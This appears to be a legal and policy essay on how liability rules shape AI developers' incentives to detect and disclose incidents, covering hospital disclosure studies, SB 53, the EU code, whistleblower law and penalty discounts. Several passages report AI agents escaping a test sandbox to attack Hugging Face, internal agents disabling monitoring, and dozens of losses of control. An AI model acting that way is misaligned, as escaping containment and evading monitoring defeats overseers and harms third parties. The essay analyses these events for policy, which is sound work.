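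Some evidence suggests that reporting attracts punishment. Arlen cites a study by Rebecca Files of American companies that corrected their published accounts. Those that reported the matter to the Securities and Exchange Commission were significantly more likely to be sanctioned. *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (2018) also found that companies paid more, and guilty executives spent longer in prison, in cases that involved an employee whistleblower. Employees may be more likely to report the worst frauds, which would explain part of the difference. But these results still give executives reason to worry about what outsiders might learn.

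The best-known evidence that openness about errors can benefit an institution comes from the University of Michigan's hospitals. In July 2001 they began to admit fault and offer compensation when an internal investigation found a medical error. If it found none, they explained why and defended the claim vigorously. By February 2003 they had fully integrated the program with their patient safety work. They learned of injuries from staff as well as from patients and their lawyers.

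*Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia, Kaufman et al., 2010) examined 1,131 claims from 1995 to 2007. Lawsuits per year fell from 38.7 before the disclosure program to 17.0 after it. The later figure would have been 22.6 if every claim still open at the end of the study had become a lawsuit. The average cost of a lawsuit fell from about $406,000 to $228,000, and total liability costs fell by 59 percent relative to the hospitals' revenue. The typical claim ended about five months sooner.

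The hospitals achieved this while compensating 43 percent of the claims made after the program began, compared with 51 percent before. The decline in claims was mainly in lawsuits. Claims that never became lawsuits also fell, but by too little to rule out chance.

However, the study had no comparison group, and malpractice claims were falling across Michigan in its later years. Kachalia and colleagues say their design cannot show that the program caused the decline at the hospitals. The hospitals employed their own doctors, had their own insurance company and often accepted legal responsibility themselves, so the results may not apply elsewhere. Richard Boothman, one of the researchers, had helped lead the program.

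The hospitals did not record whether a claim began with the patient or with their own admission, which is the most important gap for a company worried about disclosure. Kachalia and colleagues tried to count the lawsuits that disclosure had caused but could not do so reliably. The program may have led some patients to sue over errors they would otherwise never have known about, while persuading a larger number not to sue. The study therefore shows that a hospital can disclose errors without its total costs rising, but it does not rule out that some disclosures cost the hospital money.

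A later study of digestive medicine found a similar pattern. Medical Economics reported 38 claims before a disclosure program began and 28 afterward, even though nearly two-thirds of the patient visits came after it began. The average cost of a claim fell from $167,309 to $81,107. The study covered only 66 claims, so a few expensive cases could change that average a lot. It also used University of Michigan patients, so it is not an independent test.

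Research with comparison hospitals has found smaller effects. *Effects of a Communication-and-Resolution Program on Hospitals' Malpractice Claims and Costs*, a 2018 paper by Kachalia and another group of colleagues, compared four Massachusetts hospitals that had adopted a similar approach with others that had not. Some of the four did better on new claims or legal defense costs, but most other measures showed no significant change. Liability trends did not worsen at any of the four. These results are weaker support than the Michigan figures for the idea that honesty saves money, but they are fairly good evidence that honesty need not cost more.

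An AI developer might not have the same experience. A patient normally knows which hospital treated her, and an explanation, an apology and a prompt offer of compensation may be much of what she wants. The owners of a wrecked factory are businesses, probably with insurers who want their money back, so an apology is unlikely to satisfy them. They may also not know which model the criminals used, so a developer that came forward to explain what happened would also be telling them whom to sue.

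A company loses much less by admitting what happened if the owners have already traced the attack to it, and it may avoid years of legal costs and the suspicion that it is hiding something worse. The Michigan results are most relevant to that situation. Arlen's example fits better when only the company knows that its weights have leaked.

Lawsuits can also reveal facts that a company would rather keep private. Ramakrishnan cites research that found private lawyers helped start some car recalls by investigating defects. The threat of liability may therefore reduce what a company discloses voluntarily but still increase what the public eventually learns. For an AI incident, that depends on whether someone has a claim worth pursuing, and nobody did over xAI's two prompt changes.

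### Which decisions the evidence covers

The evidence is most useful for understanding a company's decisions to investigate breaches and tell outsiders about them, but it mainly concerns whether lawsuits follow. The hotline data suggest that a company has little to fear from internal reports if it acts on them. The hospital studies suggest that telling victims need not raise costs when they already know they have been harmed and by whom. Neither source measures how many investigations or disclosures companies avoid because of liability.

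The only evidence on how liability affects an employee's decision to tell a manager about a breach comes from surveys, mostly of people who fear legal trouble for themselves. These surveys don't measure what happens when the employer's liability increases and the employee's does not, as would be the case for an engineer at a large AI developer. Her decision to stay silent probably depends more on her job, her shares and how her managers treated the last person who spoke up. Liability can affect all of these through the company's response to it, but the company has considerable freedom to choose that response.

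## Are AI developers and their staff reporting incidents, and what happens when they do?

AI developers have disclosed some serious incidents, but the best-known disclosure came only after the victim had gone public. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents attacked another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI later published a good deal about the attack, probably more than the law required, and California then used some of OpenAI's admissions in a lawsuit against the company. There is no public data on how often employees report breaches inside these companies.

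### What a developer must report

California's SB 53 requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a public authority within 24 hours. The act covers four kinds of incident:

- Someone accesses, alters or takes model weights without authorization, which results in death or bodily injury.
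- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, which causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens during a test designed to elicit that behavior.

Most unsanctioned deployments fall outside this list. In the factory example, nobody was hurt, and $200 million is far below the act's $1 billion threshold for a catastrophic risk. The company would probably not have to tell California about the attack, even if the engineer had published the weights. If a hijacked machine had injured a worker, the company would have to report the leak. It still might not have to report the early launch, because in that case nobody took the weights and the criminals used the model much as any customer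 could.

New York's RAISE Act will cover similar incidents from January 2027, with a shorter deadline of 72 hours. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the European Commission's AI Office. The EU's code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets deadlines for the first report, counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved.

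| Incident | First report due under the EU code |
| --- | --- |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days |

A developer that had signed the code would therefore have to report a serious attack on a factory in Lyon, even if no one was injured. The AI Act has separate deadlines for providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. These providers normally have 15 days to report a serious incident, but 10 for a death and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

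California exempts incident reports from its public records law, so journalists cannot get them through a records request. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary without names. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* contrasts this confidentiality with data breaches, which California requires hacked companies to reveal. The act does not bar the state from using a report against the company that sent it, and someone who sues the company can still ask it for the underlying facts.

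### Which employees the law protects

SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against "covered employees" who report certain dangers or violations, but the term includes only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, their manager or a covered colleague with authority to investigate. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that her report contributed to it, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have treated her the same way anyway.

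Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous way to report, and send anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation. These updates provide the feedback that health workers often said was missing.

Other staff in California have to rely on section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, which protects any employee who tells a manager or a public authority about what she reasonably believes to be a breach of the law. In *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that this protection applies even if the person she tells already knows about the suspected breach.

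However, skipping a test that only the company requires does not in itself break the law. SB 53 obliges a large developer to follow its published safety framework, so the colleague's protection depends largely on whether that framework required the test. If it did, she is probably protected whatever her job. If only an engineering manual required it, she probably is not, unless skipping the test broke some other law. Someone who reported an unreviewed prompt edit like xAI's would usually have the same problem.

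New York's general whistleblower law suits these cases better. Section 740 of its Labor Law protects current and former employees, and some contractors, who report a breach of the law or what they reasonably believe is a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. An engineer can more easily judge whether a model is dangerous than whether a clause in a framework applies to it. The RAISE Act adds no protection for whistleblowers.

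In the EU, a 2019 whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of the AI Act. It covers employees, contractors and job applicants, and in limited circumstances protects those who go to the press. But it too concerns breaches of law, not of company rules.

A federal bill would close much of the American gap. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties, but it is not known to have become law. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report, inside or outside the company, a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger from AI. It would also cover reports of security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI technology. An employee who reported that one person could export the weights would therefore be protected even if no one had yet exported them.

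These laws give the engineer little reason to confess that she skipped the test. They restrict punishment for reporting, but the company can still dismiss her for skipping it.

### What OpenAI disclosed about Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack, with their usual safeguards against cyberattacks switched off. Agents running on the models left the closed test environment, reached the internet and spent about two and a half days attacking Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and data.

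Nobody has publicly said that an employee ordered the attack, and OpenAI later described it as involving "dangerous actions that no human directed," according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). As far as is known, the test was also authorized, so the incident was not an unsanctioned deployment. It is still the best available example of what happens to a developer that discloses a serious incident.

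Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on July 16. OpenAI maintains that it learned of its agents' role only after Hugging Face told it about the attack, according to the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the California Attorney General's Office filed in November. OpenAI made its own announcement on July 21.

KQED concluded that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack, because it caused no death, injury or catastrophe and happened during a safety evaluation. That is probably right, but the exclusion for evaluations is narrower than KQED suggests. It covers only tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking. If the agents used deception to evade OpenAI's monitoring as they got out, the company may have had to report this, provided the deception showed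 a materially greater catastrophic risk.

OpenAI published much more over the next four months:

- It released a detailed technical report and commissioned an independent one.
- It admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).
- On September 16 it adopted a framework for disclosing such incidents "even when significance is uncertain," as Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* reported, citing Reuters.
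- In early October it revealed that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.
- About a month later it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

The October disclosure comes closer to SB 53's definition than the July attack, because agents in ordinary internal use were getting around the developer's monitoring. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI also reported it to the Office of Emergency Services.

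### The lawsuits that followed

Public authorities acted before OpenAI had finished investigating. On August 3, fifteen state attorneys general demanded transparency from the company (Iowa Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). They also told it to preserve all its records of the attack. Alabama announced a subpoena three weeks later. California opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena around the end of the month.

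Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit not affected by the attack, filed the first lawsuit over it, suing OpenAI in San Francisco on September 29. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that LASST is not seeking damages but wants an order barring the company from accessing other people's computers without permission, including through its agents. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit."

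LASST argues that OpenAI broke California's computer crime statute and therefore also the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. It alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the intrusion "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness," according to Lotz (2026) in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*. The accusation concerns how they ran the tests and does not include a claim that someone chose Hugging Face as a target. LASST also cites AB 316 to stop OpenAI from blaming the agents' autonomy.

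LASST must show that it lost money or property, and it says it diverted staff and funds to respond to the attack. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court accepted that kind of loss when an organization diverts resources to defend its mission, as long as the organization did not spend them on the lawsuit. Hugging Face could show a much more direct loss, but it has not joined the case.

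California sued OpenAI on November 16. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that the company violated the Unfair Competition Law and created a public nuisance, meaning a condition that harms a community or a considerable number of people. He says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. He also accuses the company of misleading the public about how carefully it tested. These claims target the company's own decisions, much as a direct liability claim would, and don't depend on finding an employee who broke a rule.

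The state wants a court to order better monitoring and more secure testing. It also seeks any profits from the alleged misconduct and a $2,500 penalty from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). NPR reported that the state also wants monetary damages, but the title of the complaint lists only civil penalties, an injunction, abatement of the nuisance and other equitable relief.

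The total penalty depends on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted 80 losses of control once each, the two named defendants would together owe $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. Penalties for misleading statements can add up much faster. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh, calculated by counting misleading materials one by one. OpenAI may therefore face larger penalties for its assurances about safety than for the incidents. A nuisance order can be expensive too. After *People v. ConAgra* (2017), three companies agreed to pay $305 million to deal with lead paint in California homes.

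According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a higher number than it had made public. Bonta has called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents," which may overstate how similar the others were to it. IBTimes UK notes that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, and OpenAI has said that it has found no other incident as severe. It is unclear whether OpenAI volunteered the figure or gave it in response to the state's investigation. No published account says that OpenAI reported the 80 cases under SB 53.

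The two sides also disagree about how much OpenAI has told the state. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) quotes the complaint, which accuses the company of answering subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information," blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has briefed Bonta's office several times, notified the organizations affected and strengthened its safeguards. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

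No ruling had been reported in either case by November 22, when Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety* covered Bonta's latest comments on his suit.

### Did OpenAI pay for being open?

Another developer's lawyers could reasonably conclude that OpenAI's disclosures helped the state's case against it. California's complaint relies on the 80 incidents OpenAI acknowledged, its October disclosure about disabled monitoring and its own research on supervision, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If a developer had never counted its losses of control, the state would have had no such count from it to cite. This is the incentive not to look that Arlen described, and Pusateri made the same point from the company's side when complaining about being singled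 out.

OpenAI could hardly have kept the attack secret, because Hugging Face had noticed it, stopped it and announced it before OpenAI acknowledged any involvement. An investigator would probably have traced hundreds of agents to OpenAI eventually, and by then the company would have had to explain its silence too. Disclosure was its best choice, even if it foresaw the lawsuits.

OpenAI's later conduct also suggests that legal pressure does not simply make companies secretive. It adopted its disclosure framework after fifteen states had told it to keep its records, and it revealed the disabled monitoring after California had served a subpoena. It may have hoped that openness would earn it lighter treatment, or thought that the facts would come out anyway. Still, it chose what to publish, and if the state's account of the subpoenas is accurate, it was much less forthcoming with other details.

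Keeping fewer records would also be a poor defense to this suit. California mainly accuses OpenAI of failing to monitor its agents properly, so a developer that monitored less in response would invite the same claim. The suit is more likely to discourage the steps that follow monitoring. A company can log everything its agents do and still avoid classifying the results, adding them up or writing a frank report. It could also say less in public about its safety practices, so that nobody can accuse it of breaking its promises.

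The incidents without an obvious victim are more worrying. LASST's complaint lists a May attack on RubyGems, a library of shared software, and intrusions into Australian government websites that others date to June. Both became public only after July. Bonta alleges that in the weeks before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the company ignored or missed signs that they were escaping. If Hugging Face had not caught the agents, the public might still not know about the earlier cases.

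The lawsuits could produce a fuller account of what happened through discovery of OpenAI's evidence, according to Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor quoted in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026). A settlement before trial could prevent that.

So far, disclosure tends to follow when an outsider notices the harm, whatever the company might prefer. It is too early to know whether California's suit will make developers more guarded about incidents that outsiders haven't noticed. If OpenAI keeps publishing such incidents now that it knows how a state can use them, that would be fairly strong evidence that the suit isn't having this effect.

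### What happens to reports inside the companies

OpenAI's nondisclosure agreements caused a dispute in 2024, as did the non-disparagement terms in its departure papers. That July, whistleblowers complained about the nondisclosure agreements to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. According to The Daily Upside's *OpenAI Whistleblowers File SEC Complaint over NDAs*, they alleged that the agreements required staff to get OpenAI's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to give up the rewards that Congress offers whistleblowers.

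Anthropic acknowledged the same month that it, like OpenAI, had signed non-disparagement agreements with some people, and said it would not enforce them against anyone raising safety concerns. In a 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, since replaced, it promised not to impose terms that would discourage staff from raising such concerns publicly.

Both companies' published policies have also gone usefully further than the law by letting a colleague report a skipped safety test without working out whether it was illegal. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework let any employee report a possible violation of the framework and committed the company to investigate, and Anthropic had an anonymous reporting channel. Neither policy clearly covered ordinary engineering approvals, such as a review of a chatbot's prompt. A promise not to retaliate also protects employees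 less than a statute does, because the company interprets the promise and may be able to change it.

It is unclear whether staff trust these channels. California accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety, NPR reported. A separate Florida suit over ChatGPT accuses the company of suppressing internal safety warnings, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. No court has ruled on either accusation. If the California case reaches discovery, the state may be able to request internal reports and see what managers did with them.

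No outsider knows how many reports these companies receive, how many concern unsanctioned deployments, or whether the number falls after a lawsuit. A low number could mean either that staff follow the rules or that they are afraid to report violations. A company that has disclosed no incidents may still have had some. When KQED reported on the attack in July, only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed that a model had escaped its test environment. By November, Meta had also said that its systems had hacked into places they should not have.

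California will publish its first yearly totals of incident reports in 2027, including a summary from the Attorney General of reports by covered employees. These will count only reports made to the state, so they will normally omit cases where an employee tells her manager about a skipped test and gets the model taken offline before anyone is hurt.

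## Which liability rules would reward both compliance and reporting?

The best rule probably keeps the company liable for its employees' breaches but penalizes it much less if it looked for them, reported them and cooperated. The reduction should come out of penalties owed to the government, because cutting damages would leave victims with the loss. So far, AI developers have little to gain from such a reduction, because the penalties in the new state acts are tiny compared with the $200 million claim a company may face if it reports its part in the attack on the factories.

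### A high charge with a discount

Arlen and Kraakman's *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (1997) starts from two aims for liability: making a company pay for the harm its business causes, so that it doesn't take on too much dangerous work, and leading it to prevent, detect and report wrongdoing by its staff. Strict vicarious liability achieves the first aim but can discourage detection. Excusing every company that took reasonable steps would encourage detection, but a company could then launch as many risky models as it liked without paying for the accidents that still happened.

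One proposal for rewarding both compliance and reporting is a "composite" rule, which sets a high penalty for wrongdoing and reduces it for a company that carries out its enforcement duties. A company that fulfilled all of these duties would still owe the harm divided by the probability of detection.

In the earlier example, the AI developer's confidential reporting system raised its costs by revealing more breaches. Suppose the developer now reports those breaches itself and owes $2.5 million for each instead of $10 million.

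| | No system | System, full charge | System, reduced charge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breaches a year | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Average number that come to light | 1 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Charge for each | $10 million | $10 million | $2.5 million |
| Expected yearly cost | $10 million | $24 million | $6 million |

The company now saves $4 million a year, minus the cost of running the system. If the system cost nothing to run, the company would save money at any charge below about $4.17 million, which is $10 million divided by 2.4.

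The $2.5 million charge also fits Arlen and Kraakman's formula if the average breach does $1 million of harm, because four in ten breaches come to light and $1 million divided by 0.4 is $2.5 million. With the system, the company pays $6 million a year for six breaches that do $6 million of harm. Without it, the company pays $10 million for $10 million of harm. The system therefore saves the company $4 million a year, the same amount as the harm it prevents, so the company gains from buying it whenever it costs less than that harm.

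A company that has already found a breach will report it only if reporting costs less than it expects to pay for staying silent. At the 20 percent chance of discovery used earlier, silence costs $2 million on average, so the company will not volunteer to pay the discounted charge of $2.5 million. The state could lower that charge, or raise the charge for an unreported breach to $15 million, which would bring the average cost of silence to $3 million.

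The rule could also change what employees expect. Investigating a breach is expensive, so staff may doubt that the company will do it. Arlen and Kraakman point out that liability can make the company's threats to investigate credible. If an AI developer stands to save millions by investigating and reporting, its engineers have good reason to believe that it will.

### How American criminal law does it

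Federal criminal law has used a version of this approach since 1991. It starts from very broad liability, under which a company can be guilty of what an employee does within the scope of his employment even if he disobeys express instructions. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), hotels in Portland, Oregon, had joined with local businesses to attract conventions and agreed to favor suppliers who contributed money, which broke antitrust law. Hilton's managers said they had told the hotel's purchasing agent at least twice not to take part. He threatened a supplier anyway, and blamed his anger at the supplier's representative. A federal appeals court upheld the company's conviction, saying that general instructions were not enough unless the company enforced them in proportion to the obvious risk.

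Later courts went further. Arlen and Kraakman cite a 1989 decision that a compliance program, "however extensive", does not protect a company from criminal liability. For the company to be liable, the employee who committed the crime must generally have intended to benefit it, but that is easy to prove if the crime might have raised the company's profits.

For many years, companies had little to fear from a conviction. Gruner's *Towards an Organizational Jurisprudence* reports that federal courts fined the 288 companies they sentenced between 1984 and 1987 an average of $48,164. One judge, frustrated by the limits on fines, tried to "imprison" a bottling company by ordering its executives to do community service, but an appeals court overturned the order.

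Congress raised the maximum fines and created a commission to write sentencing guidelines. In 1988 the commission published a draft that resembled Arlen and Kraakman's formula. It would have added the cost of detection to the victims' loss and multiplied the sum to allow for crimes that escape punishment. The draft drew strong protests, partly because it seemed to accept crimes whose profits exceeded the harm they did. The 1991 guidelines instead give the company a culpability score based on its size, its managers' involvement and its response to the crime.

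Releasing a model without approval is not in itself a federal crime. But if the engineer in variant A also told paying customers that the model had passed every safety review, that could be fraud, and the company could be guilty too because she was trying to help it.

To calculate the fine, the court starts with a base amount that reflects the gain, the loss or the seriousness of the crime, which here is $10 million. It then multiplies that amount by a number within a range set by the company's score. The score starts at 5. It falls by 3 for an effective compliance program, and by 5 for promptly reporting the crime, cooperating fully and accepting responsibility. It rises by 5 if the company has at least 5,000 employees and a senior executive took part.

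| Who was involved | Credit | Score | Multiplier | Fine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Engineer only | None | 5 | 1 to 2 | $10 million to $20 million |
| Engineer only | Compliance program | 2 | 0.4 to 0.8 | $4 million to $8 million |
| Engineer only | Program and self-reporting | 0 or less | 0.05 to 0.2 | $0.5 million to $2 million |
| Senior executive | None | 10 | 2 to 4 | $20 million to $40 million |
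| Senior executive | Self-reporting | 5 | 1 to 2 | $10 million to $20 million |

When only the engineer is involved, the credits for a compliance program and for self-reporting together cut the fine by at least 90 percent. Self-reporting alone would bring the score to zero and produce the same fine range, so a company that reports gets nothing extra for its program. A company loses the program credit if it learns of the crime and unreasonably delays telling the authorities.

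A senior executive's involvement normally rules out the compliance credit, and self-reporting then only halves the fine. At the middle of each range, the company would be fined $15 million if it reports and $30 million if it stays silent and the government finds out. Considering the fine alone, it should report only if it thinks the chance of discovery is above 50 percent. When only the engineer is involved, the threshold is about 8 percent. Both thresholds are higher in practice because the company must also compensate victims and give up its remaining profit, whether or not it self-reports.

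Arlen's main criticism of the guidelines is that they offer the smallest percentage reductions to large companies whose managers were involved, although the government most needs help detecting crimes of that kind. She cites evidence that crimes at publicly traded companies lasted as long after the guidelines as before. Judges no longer have to follow the guidelines, though they still consult them.

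Prosecutors have offered companies much more than the guidelines do. Since 1999, Justice Department policy has encouraged prosecutors to consider leniency for companies that cooperate, often through an agreement that includes a payment and reforms but no conviction. Arlen (2022) says in *Countering Capture* that combining broad liability with leniency has helped the United States reach more criminal settlements with large companies than any other country. In an interview with Corporate Crime Reporter, *NYU Law Professor Jennifer Arlen on Turning Corporate Criminals into Corporate Cops*, she proposed clear tiers. A company that refused to report or cooperate would face conviction, while one that did everything right would avoid prosecution but lose its profits from the crime.

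Recent policies reward self-reporting even more. *Profitable Misconduct, Corporate Governance, and Law Enforcement* (Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer, 2025) describes a Justice Department promise in May 2025 not to charge companies that report themselves, cooperate fully and fix the problem. Under a 2026 policy of the federal prosecutors in Manhattan, a company that reports its own fraud can also avoid any fine or forfeiture, even if senior leaders took part or the press had already exposed the fraud. The company must make reasonable efforts to compensate its victims.

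### What other industries protect

Other designs protect particular people or documents, and each gives up something in return.

| Design | What it protects | What it gives up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aviation's confidential reports | Staff who admit an accidental breach | Penalties for some careless staff |
| Patient-safety privilege | A hospital's reports and analyses | Evidence an injured patient could use |
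| Federal environmental audit policy | Companies that find, disclose and fix violations | Most or all of the punitive part of the penalty |
| State environmental audit privileges | Companies' audit reports | Evidence for regulators and claimants |
| Ramakrishnan's extra damages | Victims' claim to full compensation | Any effect on companies that victims never successfully sue |

NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976. It removes names from reports before sharing its findings, so pilots can report mistakes without identifying themselves to the Federal Aviation Administration, which can suspend their licenses. A pilot who files a report within 10 days can normally avoid a fine or suspension, provided the breach was inadvertent and involved neither a crime nor an accident. Injured passengers can still sue.

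An engineer who carelessly skipped a test is in a similar position to the pilot, except that she fears her employer more than a regulator. A developer could copy the idea by promising not to dismiss anyone who promptly reports her own careless mistake. The promise should not cover a deliberate early launch, because staff could then break the rule and avoid dismissal by reporting themselves.

The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 protects information that hospitals prepare for and send to approved safety organizations. Claimants generally cannot obtain it or use it in court, but they can still get the patient's medical records and question the staff. For an AI developer, a similar law could protect a frank analysis of why the release system failed while leaving access logs and test results available. It would go further than attorney-client privilege because the company could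 share the analysis with engineers and other developers without losing the protection. However, it would be difficult to stop the company from putting everything useful in the protected file.

Environmental law has tried both keeping companies' audits confidential and reducing penalties for violations they report. By the end of 1996, at least 18 states had some form of privilege for environmental audits, according to Arlen and Kraakman, and some also gave immunity for violations that a company found, disclosed and corrected. They concluded that the audit privileges did not give companies the right incentives to monitor, investigate and report. Under the federal Environmental Protection Agency's policy, if a company finds a violation through a systematic audit, reports it promptly and fixes it, the agency normally waives the punitive part of the penalty but can still recover what the company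 gained by breaking the law. The policy excludes violations that cause serious actual harm.

In a 2008 study of the federal policy, Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found that plants were more likely to report their own violations if regulators had recently inspected them or taken other enforcement action against them, and if they had immunity for what they disclosed. In a 2011 study, Toffel and Short found that plants that reported violations and committed to policing themselves went on to improve their compliance and environmental performance. Companies chose whether to take part, so the discount may not have caused the improvement. Still, the results suggest that discounts work best where companies already expect to be inspected. The new state acts do not yet subject AI developers to regular outside audits.

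Ramakrishnan would raise the cost of silence instead of lowering the cost of reporting. He suggests four changes that legislatures might consider after a developer has wrongfully caused harm:

- The developer would owe extra damages or a penalty if it did not discover and disclose the harmful incident, or did not take reasonable measures to do so.
- It would owe extra if it had not hired competent, independent experts to investigate that kind of risk periodically.
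- After certain catastrophes, its officers and directors would be personally liable if it had not hired such experts.
- After certain catastrophes, the company would owe extra, or its leaders would be personally liable, if it had omitted a concrete precaution that a comparable developer used and that would plausibly have prevented the harm.

Under one version of the first proposal, the company owes extra whenever it fails to disclose, so it pays even for a breach that a good reporting system missed. Under the other, it owes extra only for failing to take reasonable measures, so a good system protects it, but courts have to decide what counts as good. The last proposal would encourage stricter release rules, because a developer that let one person export its weights could owe more if a competitor required two people. But it might discourage developers from being the first to adopt a precaution,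 or from telling competitors about it.

Ramakrishnan doubts that any such change would be enough. Liability would still discourage investigation somewhat, and a company close to insolvency might take greater risks in the hope of recovering. He therefore wants laws that require developers to investigate their risks, with independent parties checking that they do so before anyone is hurt.

### The presumption that California dropped

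California considered rewarding compliance more directly. An early version of Senate Bill 813 would have let the Attorney General approve private organizations to certify AI models as safe. In a lawsuit against a developer over injury or property damage, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care if the model was certified when the harm occurred. The claimant could have rebutted this presumption with evidence of carelessness.

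The presumption would have had little effect on the early launch. The model might not have had its certificate yet, and even if it had, a presumption about the company's care would not defeat a claim based on the engineer's negligence. The presumption could have mattered more for the engineer's publication of the weights, where the owners would have had to show that the company itself was careless. A certificate about the model's behavior is little evidence of who could copy it, but the owners would still have had to overcome the presumption. The bill also rewarded certification before an accident but offered nothing for reporting one afterward.

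Lawmakers removed the presumption from the bill, as the successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the final version on September 9, 2026. It requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for recognizing independent organizations that assess AI risks. The framework is voluntary, so no developer has to hire one of these organizations (Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*).

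Little of the presumption survives. Under the final text, as given in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit performed to a recognized standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," a lawsuit over harm from AI. A developer can therefore offer the audit as evidence of care, which a court might have allowed anyway, but the jury can give it little weight. Under the act, failing to meet one of its standards also does not by itself make anyone liable.

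### Paper programs and unpaid victims

A liability discount for compliance may reward a company for merely looking careful. According to *Organizational Misconduct*, American courts and agencies typically judge a company's care by whether it had internal compliance structures. An AI developer could write a release procedure, appoint a safety officer and train everyone once a year while its software still let one person publish a model. A better test would be for an outsider to try to export the weights with one employee's account. The authorities could also check what happened after the last few internal reports.

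Self-reporting is harder to fake, because the company has to reveal an actual breach. But a company could report trivial breaches to earn a good reputation and keep quiet about serious ones. The law should therefore give a company credit only for the breach it reports, and withdraw that credit if the report leaves out important facts.

A more basic problem with discounting compensatory damages is that victims bear the difference. If the developer owed the factory owners $50 million instead of $200 million because it had reported the early launch, the owners would bear the other $150 million. They could insure against some of that loss, but they had no control over the engineer. A discount on a penalty or on punitive damages leaves compensation intact. Privileges can also cost victims money, because a claimant who cannot obtain the key document may settle for less or lose.

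### When discounts increase harm

A discount for self-reporting also makes breaking the rules cheaper. In a mathematical model by Admati and colleagues, a company profits from misconduct even after paying its fines. It pays its manager to maximize profit, and he chooses how much misconduct to commit. Total harm can rise or fall with the discount, which tends to end the misconduct sooner but also makes each period of it more profitable, so the company does more of it.

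The model's numerical example shows how much the outcome depends on the fine. Misconduct continues until the company reports it or the authorities detect it, and the authorities have a 40 percent chance of detecting it in each period. The table gives the total harm in the model's units.

| Share of misconduct profits the full fine takes | No discount | 50% discount | 90% discount |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
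| Two-thirds | 7.9 | 9.2 | 11.6 |
| One-third | 14.6 | 14.3 | 14.5 |
| One-sixth | 17.3 | 17.2 | 17.0 |

In the model, with the highest fine, a 90 percent discount for self-reporting increases harm by 47 percent. With the lower fines, discounts reduce harm slightly, but raising the fine would reduce it far more. The company also chooses when to report. With the highest fine and a 50 percent discount, it commits misconduct for two periods and reports at the start of the third, unless it is caught first. If the opportunity for misconduct comes only once, a discount never reduces harm, because there is no continuing misconduct to stop.

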